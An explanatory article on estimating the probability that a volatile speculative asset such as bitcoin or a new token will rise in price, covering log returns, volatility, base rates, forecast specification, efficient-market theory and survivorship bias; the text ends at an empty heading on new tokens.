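# Forecasting whether a volatile speculative asset will rise: base rates, coin-flip benchmarks and short price histories

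## What a forecast of a rising price claims, and how to state it

A price forecast states what an asset will trade for at some later time. The simplest kind predicts only direction, meaning whether a share, a coin or an ounce of gold will be worth more on a given date than it is today. Direction is hard to predict for an asset whose price swings widely, though people still predict it with great confidence. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, is the usual example. It traded at $0.003 on an early exchange in 2010 and above $100,000 in 2025, according to *Analysis of possible investment in other asset classes*, which the Czech National Bank prepared when considering bitcoin for its reserves. Thousands of newer coins, or tokens, have followed, and most have only a few years of price history.

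Estimating the probability that a price will rise, or judging someone else's estimate, requires a few terms from finance and forecasting.

### Returns, volatility and benchmarks

The return on an asset is the percentage change in its price over a period. Percentages can be misleading when price moves are large. A coin that falls from $100 to $50 has a return of −50%. It must then gain 100% to get back to $100, because the second percentage applies to a smaller starting price. The average of the two returns is +25%, even though the holder ends up with the same amount they started with.

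Analysts avoid this problem by using the log return, the natural logarithm of the end price divided by the start price. The fall from $100 to $50 is a log return of ln(50/100) = −0.693, and the recovery is ln(100/50) = +0.693. They sum to zero because the price ends where it began. Log returns add up over time because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For a 1% rise, the log return (0.995%) and the percentage return hardly differ, so the choice between them matters much more for a token that can lose nine tenths of its value than for a government bond.

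Volatility (σ) is the standard deviation of log returns, which is roughly how far a typical return lies from the average. It is usually stated as a yearly figure. The Czech National Bank measured weekly changes in bitcoin's price since 2020 and found a standard deviation of 8.6%. If each week's move is independent of the last, the spread grows with the square root of time, so the yearly figure is about 62% (8.6% × √52). The same calculation gave about 20% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, 16% for gold and 6% for US government bonds. Volatility doesn't measure direction, so a price that rises sharply can have the same σ as one that falls sharply.

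Direction enters a forecast through drift, the average rate at which a price grows, but "drift" can mean either of two quantities. One is μ, the growth rate of the expected price, which is the probability-weighted average of all possible prices. The other is the average log return, which in the standard model equals μ − σ²/2, where σ is volatility. The difference is negligible for a bond fund, but at 62% volatility it is 0.62²/2, or about 19 percentage points a year, so a figure for bitcoin's drift means little until its author says which quantity it is.

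A probability forecast says how likely an event is, such as a 60% chance that a coin's price will be higher on June 30. Judging the forecast requires a benchmark, a simple rule that a skilled forecaster should beat. The coin-flip benchmark always gives a rise a 50% chance. A similar benchmark for forecasts of the price itself is the naive forecast, which sets the future price equal to today's.

A base rate is a more demanding benchmark than a coin flip. It is the share of similar assets that rose over the same length of time, and the group of past cases used to calculate it is called the reference class. Jump Crypto's *New Markets, Efficient Markets* (2022) tracked the value in bitcoin of about 2,000 new tokens, assuming that a buyer bought each one on the day it reached a certain size, usually a total market value of $20 million. A year later, 84% were worth less than the buyer had paid.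 The base rate of a rise against bitcoin in that reference class is therefore about 16%, well below the 50% of a coin flip.

### What makes an asset speculative

High volatility alone does not make an asset speculative. When the Czech National Bank compared bitcoin with Nvidia, Tesla and Meta from 2017 to 2025, at least one of the three stocks was more volatile than bitcoin most of the time. Bitcoin differs from those stocks in having no earnings. An analyst can estimate a company's future profits, discount them to the present and compare the resulting value, however rough, with the share price. Fabio Panetta of the European Central Bank, in remarks published by Markets Media, argued that nobody can do this for unbacked crypto-assets because they generate no financial flows to discount. Metals pay no income either, but Gensler, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in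 January 2024 that they have consumer and industrial uses, whereas bitcoin is "primarily a speculative, volatile asset".

The economist Keynes drew this distinction in 1936 in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*. He used "enterprise" for forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life and "speculation" for forecasting the psychology of the market. He compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible entrant ignores their own taste and guesses what the others will guess. Keynes had shares in mind, so being speculative is a matter of degree. But a forecaster can also judge a share by its profits and dividends, while a coin that pays nothing gives them little to go on except past prices and the mood of buyers.

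A "short price history" here means a record too brief to measure an asset's drift usefully. For an asset as volatile as bitcoin, even decades of prices can be too few, and bitcoin has only about sixteen years. The Czech National Bank found that bitcoin's average growth was 65% a year from 2020 to 2025 but 2.3% a year from 2018 to 2022. Although the two periods share three years, a forecaster would make very different forecasts from them.

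### Turning "much higher" into a question

Nobody could ever mark the statement "this coin is going much higher" right or wrong, though most people would hear it as a forecast. Forecasters check for this problem with the clairvoyance test, which they associate with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, describes the test as whether a genuine clairvoyant, looking into the future, could tell you definitively if the event happened. The statement fails because even a clairvoyant who could see every future price would still need to know what "much higher" meant, and by when.

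Loose wording causes trouble even among people who take forecasting seriously. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on restaurant food made from cultured animal products. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the terms did not define "restaurant" or "regularly sell", and an arbiter had to decide. Prices are already numbers, but a price forecast must still specify at least eight things.

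A forecast should first identify the asset precisely. Several versions of a coin may have similar names, so Kalshi's *CRYPTO*, an American exchange's standard contract for betting on coin prices, requires the exchange to name the version or ticker. A coin's units can also change. In October 2020 the project Aave replaced its token LEND with a new one, AAVE, giving one AAVE for every 100 LEND. A chart that joins the two price histories without adjustment shows the price of one token rising a hundredfold, although holders gained nothing from the change.

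A forecast also needs a specified price source, because bitcoin trades on many exchanges and one of them occasionally shows a price far from the rest. Live Bitcoin News reported that on Christmas Day 2025, bitcoin dropped 72% to $24,111 for about three seconds on a single thinly traded pair on the exchange Binance, while the pair that accounts for most of the trading stayed stable. Blockworks' *Binance.US shows bitcoin ‘flash pump’ to $138K* describes a few seconds in which Binance's American arm displayed a price almost 400% above the price elsewhere. That price would have seemed to confirm a forecast of six-figure bitcoin. According to Kalshi's *Crypto Markets*, most of the exchange's price contracts address this problem by settling on an index that the firm CF Benchmarks computes from several exchanges, averaged over the final 60 seconds.

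The starting price matters more than people tend to notice. Daodu (2026) reports in *Bitcoin Price Prediction* that on November 14, 2026, bitcoin needed to rise 21% to reach $80,000, which implies a price of about $66,100. That was a third or more below its 2025 price of over $100,000, but about 8% above its price on the morning of June 24, 2026, when a contract on a page of the Robinhood brokerage app, *BTC 15 min · 10:45–11:00 AM EDT* (2026), had a starting price of $61,068.15. Of two people who said "bitcoin will be higher by mid-November," one could therefore be right and the other wrong, depending on when they said it. A fixed target is also harder to reach from a lower starting price. From the June price, bitcoin needed to rise 31% to reach $80,000.

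A forecast that a coin will reach a target price can't be proved wrong unless it has a deadline, because the coin could still reach the target later. "Soon" and "this cycle" have the same problem, since the forecaster can stretch them afterward. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires absolute dates, and the site's guidelines also call for a time zone, which matters for an asset that trades around the clock. The wording around the date needs care too, because "above $80,000 on December 31" is a harder condition to meet than "above $80,000 at any time before December 31".

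The probability that a price will finish above a target depends on the deadline, even if the forecaster's opinion of bitcoin stays the same. As a rough illustration, let log returns follow a bell curve with an average of zero and 62% volatility. A price that starts 21% short of its target on November 14 then has about a 20% chance of finishing above it on December 31, and about a 38% chance of finishing above it a year later.

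The threshold matters at least as much. Under the same assumptions, the chance of any rise is 50% at both dates, while the chance that the price doubles is around 13% after a year and about one in a thousand by December 31. The last figure is too low, because bitcoin makes extreme moves more often than a bell curve implies. "Much higher" could mean any of these. The threshold also includes how ties are treated. In Kalshi's general contract, "above" means strictly greater, whereas the Robinhood contract pays out if the later average is "at least" the earlier one. An exact tie is rare for bitcoin, which is quoted to the cent, but the price of a token that hardly trades may well stay the same for the whole period, and then the tie rule decides the outcome.

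Most forecasters mean the price in dollars but don't say so. A gain in dollars can hide a loss against bitcoin. In an example from Jump Crypto, a token costs 1 bitcoin today and half a bitcoin tomorrow, while bitcoin rises from $1 to $4. The token has gone from $1 to $2, a return of +100% in dollars and −50% in bitcoin. In log returns, the token's +0.693 in dollars is the sum of bitcoin's +1.386 and the token's −0.693 against bitcoin. The token's buyer doubled their money but would have quadrupled it by holding bitcoin. A forecaster who picks tokens during a general boom can look skilled in dollar terms just because the whole market rose.

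A forecast that one asset will outperform another can also come true when both prices fall. Under the rules of Kalshi's *BTCVSGOLD*, a contract on whether bitcoin will outperform gold, the answer is Yes if bitcoin loses 5.1% while gold loses 12.8%. Cash is perhaps the fairest benchmark for somebody deciding whether to hold a coin at all. If a coin goes from $100 to $103 in a year while a savings account pays 4%, the holder earns less than the saver. Over very long periods, inflation can also exceed a price rise, and the Metaculus checklist generally recommends adjusting prices for it when the date is ten or more years away.

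A price forecast also needs a rule for what happens if no price is available. For bitcoin, the cause would mostly be a data feed failing at the wrong moment. The contract on bitcoin and gold handles this by waiting up to 24 hours, then averaging the latest prices on three named exchanges. For a small token, the more likely cause is that exchanges drop it and it no longer has a price. A forecaster who cancels such questions removes the worst failures from the record. Kalshi's general contract resolves to No when data is missing. This is reasonable for a bet on a rise, but a bet that the price will be "below $1" also resolves to No, even though the forecaster was right to expect a fall. For a token that may stop trading, it is safer to state in advance that a coin with no market counts as worth zero.

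The forecast also needs a numerical probability, because "likely" can mean 55% to one person and 90% to another, and a forecaster who uses the word can choose between those meanings afterwards. Numerical forecasts can also be scored in bulk, for instance with the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between probabilities and outcomes. A single outcome still can't refute a 70% forecast, since an event with that probability fails to happen three times in ten.

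With these details added, the boast might read as follows. On November 14, 2026, with bitcoin at about $66,100, the forecaster gives a 35% chance that one bitcoin will be worth more than $80,000 at 5 p.m. New York time on December 31, 2026. The price will be the 60-second average of the CF Bitcoin Real-Time Index or, if the index is unavailable, the average of the latest prices on Coinbase, Kraken and Bitstamp. This sounds less confident than the original but is a bolder claim, because 35% is well above the 20% estimated from volatility alone, and the forecaster now needs to explain the difference.

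### A probable rise, a positive expected return and a good purchase

Even a well-specified forecast of a rise is easy to mistake for advice to buy. Whether to buy also depends on the expected return, which is the average of all possible returns weighted by their probabilities. The expected return can be negative even when a rise is likely, or positive when a rise is unlikely.

The trader and essayist Nassim Taleb recalls in *Fooled by Randomness* (in a passage reproduced by Hedge Fund Alpha) that he told colleagues the market would probably go up over the next week, but that he preferred to bet against it. They found this contradictory until he explained the sizes of the moves. If the market has a 70% chance of rising, by 1% on average, and a 30% chance of falling, by 10% on average, the expected return is 0.7 × 1% − 0.3 × 10% = −2.3%. A buyer would lose money on average even though the market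 would probably rise.

New tokens have shown the reverse pattern. One month after purchase, 65% of the tokens in Jump Crypto's sample had lost value against bitcoin and the median return was −24%, but the mean return was +12%. A few very large gains can lift the mean this far above the median. The best performer in the sample, the game token Axie Infinity, returned 9,000% in a year. If one token in a hundred did that and the other 99 lost 90% each, the average return would be slightly above zero, but the chance that any given token rose would be 1%. Such averages can depend heavily on which tokens are included. When Jump Crypto left out the tokens launched up to the end of 2017, the one-month mean fell from 12% to about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. High volatility alone can also keep the chance of a rise below one half while the expected return stays positive.

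The two claims therefore need different evidence. A forecaster can estimate the chance of a rise by counting how often prices rose, but estimating the expected return also requires knowing how large the gains and losses were, including rare ones that a short record may not contain.

Whether the asset is a good purchase also depends on the alternatives and on the buyer. One common way to compare assets is the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the interest on safe cash, divided by volatility. The Czech National Bank calculated that from January 2021 to July 2025 bitcoin returned an average of 50% a year and the S&P 500 14%, but that their Sharpe ratios were similar, at 0.75 and 0.71. The bank warned that shifting the period by a few months can change such ratios dramatically, and that the comparison was not in itself a reason to hold bitcoin or to avoid it. It still had to consider how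 to store the coins, what funds charge (0.25% a year at one large bitcoin fund, 1.5% at another) and how the purchase would affect the rest of its reserves.

An ordinary buyer has a similar but shorter list. Somebody who needs the money for rent in three months cannot wait out a 40% fall, however good the average outcome. Somebody buying a tiny token on an obscure exchange may pay more in trading costs than they gain from a rise in the quoted price. The holding period matters even to buyers who are sure of an asset's worth. Keynes wrote that it is not sensible to pay 25 for an investment you believe to be worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 three months later.

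## Why the starting probability is close to one half

Before looking at any charts, a forecaster can give a freely traded asset roughly a 50% chance of being worth more tomorrow than today. Economists support this estimate with an argument about competition between traders. The argument does not prove that the chance is exactly 50%, and for a very volatile asset over a year or more, it can imply a chance well below 50%.

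### Why a foreseeable rise comes early

Suppose traders learn that a cryptocurrency trading at $100 will trade at $110 tomorrow. None of them will sell at $100, and buyers will keep raising their bids as long as they can still profit. The price will therefore rise to about $110 today, leaving little or no rise for tomorrow.

Real news is less certain. Suppose traders instead think the coin has a 60% chance of trading at $110 tomorrow and a 40% chance of trading at $95. The expected price is 0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $95 = $104. Traders expect a profit from buying below $104 or selling above it, so their trades bring the price to about $104. After that, only new information can move the price, because traders have already acted on the old information. If this happens every day, the price follows a random walk, which means nobody can predict its next change from its past changes. For example, five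 rises in a row don't help a trader predict the next change, because every other trader has seen them too.

At $104, though, the coin still has a 60% chance of rising. The bidding has removed the expected profit, because a 60% chance of gaining $6 offsets a 40% chance of losing $9, but it has not made the odds even. Gains and losses that cancel out on average are equally likely only if they are also equally large. For a heavily traded asset over a short period, they are roughly the same size, so the chance of a rise is close to 50%.

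### From Regnault to Fama

The earliest known version of the argument is in *Calcul des chances et philosophie de la bourse*, published in 1863 by Jules Regnault, a French broker's assistant. Jovanovic (2018), in *New elements on Jules Regnault's Calcul des chances*, credits him with the first statement that stock market prices move randomly and the first test of it on data. Regnault also found that prices stray from their starting point in proportion to the square root of the time elapsed, the rule used to convert bitcoin's weekly volatility into a yearly figure. According to Jovanovic and Le Gall (2001), in *Does God practice a random walk?*, he used a random walk for short-term speculation but a separate model to estimate the long-run mean value of the French government's 3% bond.

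The mathematician Louis Bachelier developed the idea into a full theory in his doctoral thesis, *Théorie de la spéculation* (1900). He reasoned that at any quoted price there are as many buyers as sellers, so traders as a whole expect neither a rise nor a fall. If they collectively thought a different price more likely, they would already be quoting it. He concluded that a speculator's expected gain is zero.

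Bachelier applied this principle to the same 3% bond and showed how far the probability can move from 50% when an asset's price is stable. The bond paid interest worth 25 centimes a month. Someone who bought it forward, for settlement at the end of the month, usually paid a smaller monthly charge to keep the position open, which left about 8 centimes of the interest. Bachelier calculated that such a buyer had a 55% chance of a profit after a month and 65% after a year. If the charge had been as large as the interest, the chance would have been 50%. A buyer who paid cash and kept all the interest had a 64% chance after 30 days and 89% after a year. The 3 francs of interest a year usually outweighed any fall in the bond's price because the price moved so little. His figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.4 francs a year, on a price of roughly 104 francs.

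Economists paid little attention to Bachelier for sixty years. According to the economics website Econlib, the statistician Maurice Kendall found in 1953 that weekly returns on British stock indices were independent of one another, and Harry Roberts found much the same for the Dow Jones index in 1959. Economists had no explanation for these findings until 1965, when Paul Samuelson supplied one in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (reprinted in 2015).

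Samuelson's proof concerned futures, which are contracts to buy something at a later date. It assumes that today's futures price equals the price traders expect at delivery. Traders will revise that estimate as they learn more, but if they expected to revise it upward tomorrow, they would raise it today. The expected change is therefore zero, and past changes don't help predict the next one. A price is called a martingale if its expected next value, given everything known now, is its current value, or E(Pₜ₊₁ | information at t) = Pₜ. The $104 coin fits this definition even though it will probably rise. Samuelson then extended the result to prices with a constant average percentage gain, which suits stocks better because few people would hold them if they expected no return.

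*Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) defines an efficient market as one in which prices always "fully reflect" available information. That definition is too general to test, so Fama restated it in terms of expected returns. Each asset has a normal expected return that compensates holders for its risk, and no trading rule that uses only available information has a higher expected return. The normal return can be well above zero, or it can be negative for an asset that works like insurance because it tends to rise when everything else falls.

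Efficiency in this sense requires neither a 50% chance of a rise nor a random walk. A random walk is a stronger condition, under which the whole distribution of returns stays the same from day to day. Even then, Fama pointed out, past returns are the best guide to that distribution, and only their order is useless. A forecaster who believes in random walks can therefore still use how often an asset rose in the past, but has no reason to give last week's move extra weight. Tests that reject the random walk reveal little about efficiency. Lo and MacKinlay, who rejected it for American stocks in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, noted that prices set by perfectly rational traders need not form a martingale.

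### The probability of a rise as a formula

Replacing "close to one half" with a number takes an assumption about the shape of returns. The standard one is that log returns are independent and follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Over T years the log return then has an average of (μ − σ²/2)T, where μ is the growth rate of the expected price and σ is the volatility, both per year. Its standard deviation is σ√T. The price has risen if the log return is above zero, and the chance of that depends only on how many standard deviations the average lies above or below zero. Dividing one by the other gives

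P(rise) = Φ((μ − σ²/2)√T / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Φ(0) is 0.5, and near zero each extra 0.1 inside the brackets adds about 4 percentage points.

The term σ²/2 is there because equal log returns up and down do not produce equal gains and losses in dollars. A log return of +0.8 takes $100 to $223, while −0.8 takes it to $45, so the average price is $134 even though the average log return is zero. If log returns follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, the expected price is the starting price times e^(m + s²/2). For the expected price to grow at the rate μ, the average log return must therefore be μ − σ²/2 a year.

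Half of all log returns lie above m, so the median price is the starting price times e^m, and it grows only at the rate μ − σ²/2. The chance of a rise depends on how this median compares with today's price.

The table applies the formula to a stock index and two more volatile assets, counting a day as 1/252 of a year.

| Asset | μ | σ | μ − σ²/2 | Rise over a day | Rise over a year | Rise over ten years |
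|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock index | 8% | 16% | 6.7% | 51.1% | 66% | 91% |
| Volatile asset | 20% | 50% | 7.5% | 50.4% | 56% | 68% |
| Very volatile asset | 20% | 80% | −12% | 49.6% | 44% | 32% |

Over a day, all three have a nearly even chance of rising, because the drift is small relative to the typical swing. Drift grows in proportion to time, while the typical swing grows only with the square root of time, so drift matters more over longer periods. Over a year, the index is the most likely to rise, even though it has the lowest expected growth.

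The very volatile asset's expected price is 22% higher after a year, but its median price is 11% lower, and it is more likely to fall than rise. After ten years, the expected price is more than seven times the starting price, while the median is 30% of it. The highest 5% of outcomes account for about four fifths of that expected price. Somebody who bought one such asset would probably lose money, though somebody who bought many that moved independently might do very well.

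If a price is a martingale, μ = 0 and the formula gives a chance of a rise below 50%. At bitcoin's volatility of about 62%, the chance is 38% over a year. For it to be 50%, bitcoin's expected price must grow by σ²/2, or about 19% a year, so a forecaster who says "50%, because I have no idea" has assumed a fairly high expected return. Bachelier avoided this problem because he applied his bell curve to price changes in francs, where the mean and the median coincide. His method allows prices below zero, a possibility that was negligible for his bond, as he said, but isn't for a volatile token.

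How much this matters depends on the deadline. Nobody knows bitcoin's μ, and a short price history does little to narrow it down. If μ is between zero and 40% a year, the chance of a rise is between 49.4% and 50.7% over a day and between 46% and 54% over a month. A forecaster can start from 50% for either deadline and lose almost no accuracy. Over a year the range is 38% to 63%, and 50% is only a convenient point near the middle.

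### Predicting direction from volatility

Volatility changes over time, and traders can partly predict it, since turbulent weeks tend to follow turbulent weeks. The chance of a rise in the formula depends on σ, so it is also partly predictable, even when nobody can predict anything about the average return. Christoffersen and Diebold (2006) showed in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics* that this holds as long as the expected return is not zero.

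For the stock index, with μ fixed at 8%, the formula gives a 59% chance of a rise in a calm month, when volatility is 10% a year, and 51% in a turbulent month, when it is 30%. The drift is the same in both months, but it is larger relative to the noise in the calm one. For an asset with a μ of 20%, the chance of a rise is 53% in a month when volatility is 40% and 47% when it is 100%, so the best guess changes from a rise to a fall. If the average log return is zero, volatility doesn't affect the chance of a rise, because the bell curve is centered on "no change" however wide it is.

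A volatility forecast should help most over horizons of weeks or months, though even there it moves the probability by only a few points. Over one day, the index's two figures shrink to about 52% and 50%. Over several years, today's volatility is little help in predicting the average volatility to come.

This is all consistent with an efficient market. The expected return in these examples is the same in calm and turbulent months, so knowing the direction a little better does not by itself raise a buyer's expected profit. It still improves a probability forecast, which is a reason to judge forecasts of direction separately from trading results.

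### Fat tails and skew

Real returns have fat tails, meaning that very large moves happen much more often than a bell curve predicts. Bachelier's own data contained a hint of this. Under his theory, the bond's daily change should have been smaller than 9 centimes about half the time, but it was smaller on 815 of 1,452 days, or 56%. Occasional days with very large moves would explain the excess of quiet days, because they would inflate the average swing.

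Fama's 1965 article *Behavior of Stock-Market Prices* separates the random walk theory into two hypotheses, that successive price changes are independent and that they follow some probability distribution. The distribution need not be normal, and any distribution that is symmetric around zero gives a 50% chance of a rise, however fat its tails.

When the average log return is not zero, fat tails push the probability slightly further from 50%. If a few huge moves account for much of the volatility, ordinary moves must be smaller, so the drift is larger relative to them. Replacing the bell curve with a common fat-tailed alternative, a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same average and volatility, changes the table's one-year figures from 56% to about 59% and from 44% to about 41%. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot proposed that the tails are even fatter, so fat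 that the variance of price changes is infinite, a hypothesis Fama examined in *Mandelbrot and the Stable Paretian Hypothesis*. If Mandelbrot is right, σ has no true value to put in the formula, but the symmetry argument for 50% still holds.

Skew, or lopsidedness in the distribution of returns, is a more serious objection because it separates the mean from the median. An asset that usually creeps up and occasionally crashes has negative skew, and it rises more than half the time even if its average log return is zero. As a rule of thumb for moderate skew, the chance of a rise is about 50% minus 6.6 points for each unit of skewness, so a skewness of −1 gives roughly 57% and +1 gives roughly 43%. The effect fades as independent returns add up, so a daily skewness of −1 changes the chance of a rise over a month of 21 trading days by only about 1.5 points.

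When returns are extremely skewed, the rule of thumb fails and the probability of a rise can be almost anything. For example, most of Jump Crypto's new tokens had fallen against bitcoin after a month, even though their average return was positive. A forecaster could not have predicted how many would fall by correcting a bell curve, so it is more sensible to count past cases.

### Bubbles

Speculative prices often rise for months on little more than enthusiasm and then collapse. Such a bubble can be consistent with a fair game, even though 50% looks far too low during the rise and too high in hindsight.

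A hypothetical asset has a 5% chance each month of losing half its value and otherwise gains 2.6%. Its expected monthly change is almost exactly zero, because 0.95 × 1.026 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 1. The asset rises in 95% of months, so someone who always predicted a monthly rise would appear skilled. But it is higher after a year only 54% of the time, and after two years only 29%, because a single crash wipes out more than two years of gains.

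Real prices are also noisier than this. If the coin has bitcoin's ordinary volatility on top of the crash risk, and its expected change is still zero, the chance of a rise is about 50% over a month and 37% over a year. Without the bubble, the chances would be 46% and 38%, so the bubble adds a few points over a month and makes almost no difference over a year.

A forecaster who believes a bubble has made the price too high has reason to lower the probability of a rise, but by less over short periods. If the expected price of a cryptocurrency as volatile as bitcoin falls at 30% a year, which is a very pessimistic assumption, the chance of a rise is 21% over a year but 41% over the next month. The forecaster would need some evidence about when the fall will come to justify a much lower figure for the month.

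### Thin markets

The competition argument is weakest for assets that few people trade. Fama listed trading costs, information that some investors lack, and disagreement over what the information means as potential sources of inefficiency. None of them makes a market inefficient by itself. Large trading costs, for example, may reduce the number of trades while prices still reflect the available information. But a small token on an obscure exchange may have all three problems and only a handful of traders to correct pricing mistakes.

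If the price adjusts slowly to news, successive returns become correlated. For normally distributed returns with mean zero and correlation ρ, the chance that the next return has the same sign as the last is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. A correlation of 0.1 gives 53%, and a correlation of 0.3, which would be very high for a major asset, gives 60%.

A single piece of news can matter more. Suppose a token with 100% volatility and no other drift receives news that makes it worth 10% more, but its price rises only 4% on the first day. If the rest of the adjustment comes over the following week, the chance of a further rise that week is about 63%, compared with 47% without the news. Of the objections considered here, slow adjustment is the best reason to depart from 50% over a short period, but the forecaster needs to know the news and how much the price has yet to move.

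Thin trading can also lower the figure. If a token does not trade on one day in five, its last quoted price does not change on those days. The chance of a strict rise from one day to the next is then about 40%, even if rises and falls are equally common on the other days.

Trading costs are one reason a foreseeable rise can last long enough for a forecaster to notice it. After the news about the token, the price still has about 5.8% to rise, but a trader who pays 3% in fees and unfavorable prices to buy and another 3% to sell would spend the whole gain on trading.

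## Choosing a base rate

To improve on a coin flip, a forecaster can count how often similar assets have risen. The forecaster must first decide which assets belong in the reference class, what period and unit to use, and how to treat assets that no longer trade. Any of these decisions can change the base rate by ten percentage points or more.

### How often a stock index rises

A broad stock index is the simplest case because it has a long record and continues when companies in it fail, as others replace them. According to Carson Group's *Time Is Your BFF When It Comes to Investing*, the S&P 500 has risen on 53.0% of days since 1950, and in 56.6% of weeks, 60.4% of months and 71.4% of years. The count in A Wealth of Common Sense's *The Ups and the Downs of the Stock Market* (2026), which starts in 1928, implies that the American market rose in 72 of the 98 years through 2025, or 73%.

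The bell-curve formula gave a stock index a 51.1% chance of rising over a day and 66% over a year. The actual daily figure is higher, probably because stock returns have fat tails and are skewed toward sudden falls. The difference between the formula's yearly figure and the actual one may be due to luck, since a true rate of 70% could produce an observed share of rising years anywhere from about 61% to 79% in 98 years of data.

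A base rate is useful only for the horizon it measures. Applying the yearly figure to next month would overstate the chance of a rise by 11 points. For very long horizons, history also offers few cases. Carson Group reports that the index was higher after 90.4% of ten-year periods, but only about seven separate decades have passed since 1950, and no fraction of seven equals 90.4%. The periods must overlap, so 1950–1960 and 1951–1961 count as two cases even though they share nine years. *Hold Time* explicitly uses overlapping periods and gets 92% for January 1950 to April 2010. Because of the overlap, both figures rest on far fewer independent cases than they appear to.

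The daily rate also varies from year to year. Crestmont Research's *Percentage Positive and Negative Days Across Various Periods* (2025) shows it between 51.3% and 54.9% in every decade since the 1970s, but at 59.7% in 2019 and 43.0% in 2022. With about 252 trading days in a year, chance alone can easily move the rate six percentage points from its long-run average. The 2019 figure is within that range, but the 2022 figure is well outside it. Forecasters in January 2022 didn't know what kind of year was coming, so the long-run rate was still the sensible starting point.

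### From the index to a single stock

Single stocks rise less often than the index they belong to, so the index's base rate is too high for them. *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) compares 25,967 common stocks on the main American exchanges from 1926 to 2016 with one-month Treasury bills and with the market as a whole, weighted by company size. Treasury bills are short-term loans to the US government and a common stand-in for cash. All returns include reinvested dividends.

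| Horizon | Share that rose | Share that beat Treasury bills | Share that beat the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 48.4% | 47.8% | 46.3% |
| Calendar year | 55.7% | 51.6% | 44.4% |
| Decade | 56.3% | 49.5% | 37.3% |
| Lifetime | 49.5% | 42.6% | 30.8% |

In the monthly row, fewer than half of the returns were positive and fewer than half were negative, because 4.76% were exactly zero. Such ties come mostly from the coarse rounding of share prices before 2001. The forecasting question should state how ties are treated, and the base rate should count them the same way.

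An index rises more often than its members because a few big winners raise the average while the typical stock lags. This effect grows with time, so the share of stocks that beat the market falls steadily from the monthly row to the lifetime row.

Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, extended the work to 29,754 stocks from 1926 to 2025. The median stock returned −6.87% over its lifetime, and 48.2% of stocks had a positive return. Morningstar's *Unconventional wisdom* reports from the same study that 41.17% beat Treasury bills and that the median stock was listed for only 6.8 years. Because these lifetimes range from a few months to a hundred years, the 48.2% figure doesn't give the chance of a rise over any particular horizon.

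The same is true outside America. The W. P. Carey School of Business's *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, a summary of Bessembinder's research by his university, reports that 55.2% of American stocks and 57.4% of non-American stocks did worse than Treasury bills between 1991 and 2020.

A narrower class can help if the forecaster can tell in advance which assets belong to it. Company size meets this condition because anyone can look up a company's market value before making the forecast. Bessembinder sorted stocks into ten groups by their market value at the start of each period. In the largest tenth, 65.0% rose over a year and 81.3% over a decade, compared with 47.9% and 42.4% in the smallest tenth. So a forecaster who knows only a company's size can do better than one who uses the average for all stocks.

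### Leaving out the dead

Bessembinder also grouped the stocks by whether and how they left the market. Of the stocks still trading in 2016, 64.1% had a positive lifetime return, compared with 73.8% of those that left through a merger, exchange of shares or liquidation, and 9.8% of those that the exchanges delisted. Bessembinder noted that these differences are of limited use to somebody who can't predict which group a stock will join.

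These figures show how survivorship bias works. An analyst who downloads the history of every stock now trading gets 64.1%, but the figure for all stocks was 49.5%. The download leaves out companies that failed. It also leaves out some winners, because shareholders usually gain when a rival buys their company, but the failures outweigh them. Bessembinder avoided the bias by counting each stock for whatever part of the period it was listed and including its final delisting return. Requiring a full decade of prices for the decade row would have removed most of the failures from it.

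The problem is worse for cryptocurrencies because so many of them have died. Any history of them needs a definition of death, since a token can go on trading in tiny amounts for years. Lee's *Dead Coins*, a count by the price-tracking company CoinGecko, treats a coin as dead once nobody actively trades it. By this definition, 53.2% of the coins on the company's GeckoTerminal service had died by the end of 2025, and 86.3% of those deaths occurred in that year.

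The 53.2% is a rough figure. Lee's yearly counts add up to 13.4 million deaths, which is 66% of his stated total of "nearly 20.2 million" projects, so the percentage must be based on a different total. The count also leaves out most tokens from pump.fun, a website where anybody can create a token in minutes, because it includes only those that "graduated" to wider trading. A different CoinGecko dataset, described in *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* (2025), held 18,622 listed coins and 29,230 inactive ones in September 2025, so 61% of its coins were dead.

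These percentages show how much of the record an analyst loses by starting from a list of coins that trade today. They are not base rates for a rise, because a token launched in December 2025 had little time to fail by the end of that month, and a token that survived might still have lost 95% of its value.

Liebi and Stöckl (2022), in *Survivorship and Delisting Bias in Cryptocurrency Markets*, measured survivorship bias in 3,904 cryptocurrencies from 2014 to 2021. Leaving out dead coins inflated the average return by 0.93% a year with coins weighted by market value, and by 62.19% a year with coins weighted equally. The first figure is small because bitcoin and a few other large survivors make up most of the market's value. A base rate counts every coin equally, so the second figure is the better guide to how badly a count of survivors can mislead. But it measures average return, so it doesn't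 translate directly into a share of coins that rose.

The bias can also enter through sources that look complete. Blockworks Research, a crypto research firm, found that small tokens had significantly higher returns than large ones when it sampled from old lists of the top 200 coins. The difference disappeared when it used all tokens. The lists were compiled at the time, but a small token only appeared on one if it had once grown large enough to enter the top 200. Sun and Kristoufek (2021) compared crypto portfolios chosen from coins known to have survived with portfolios chosen from the coins available at the time, and reached completely different investment conclusions.

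Dead coins are hard to include in a base rate because their last quoted price can be years old and far above what any buyer would pay. Blockworks Research therefore counted a token as a winner only if at least $10,000 of it had traded in its final month, but counted losers regardless of trading volume. This rule lowered the share of tokens that beat bitcoin from 5.2% to 4.1%, so about a fifth of the apparent winners were tokens that hardly anyone could have sold.

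### What happened to new tokens

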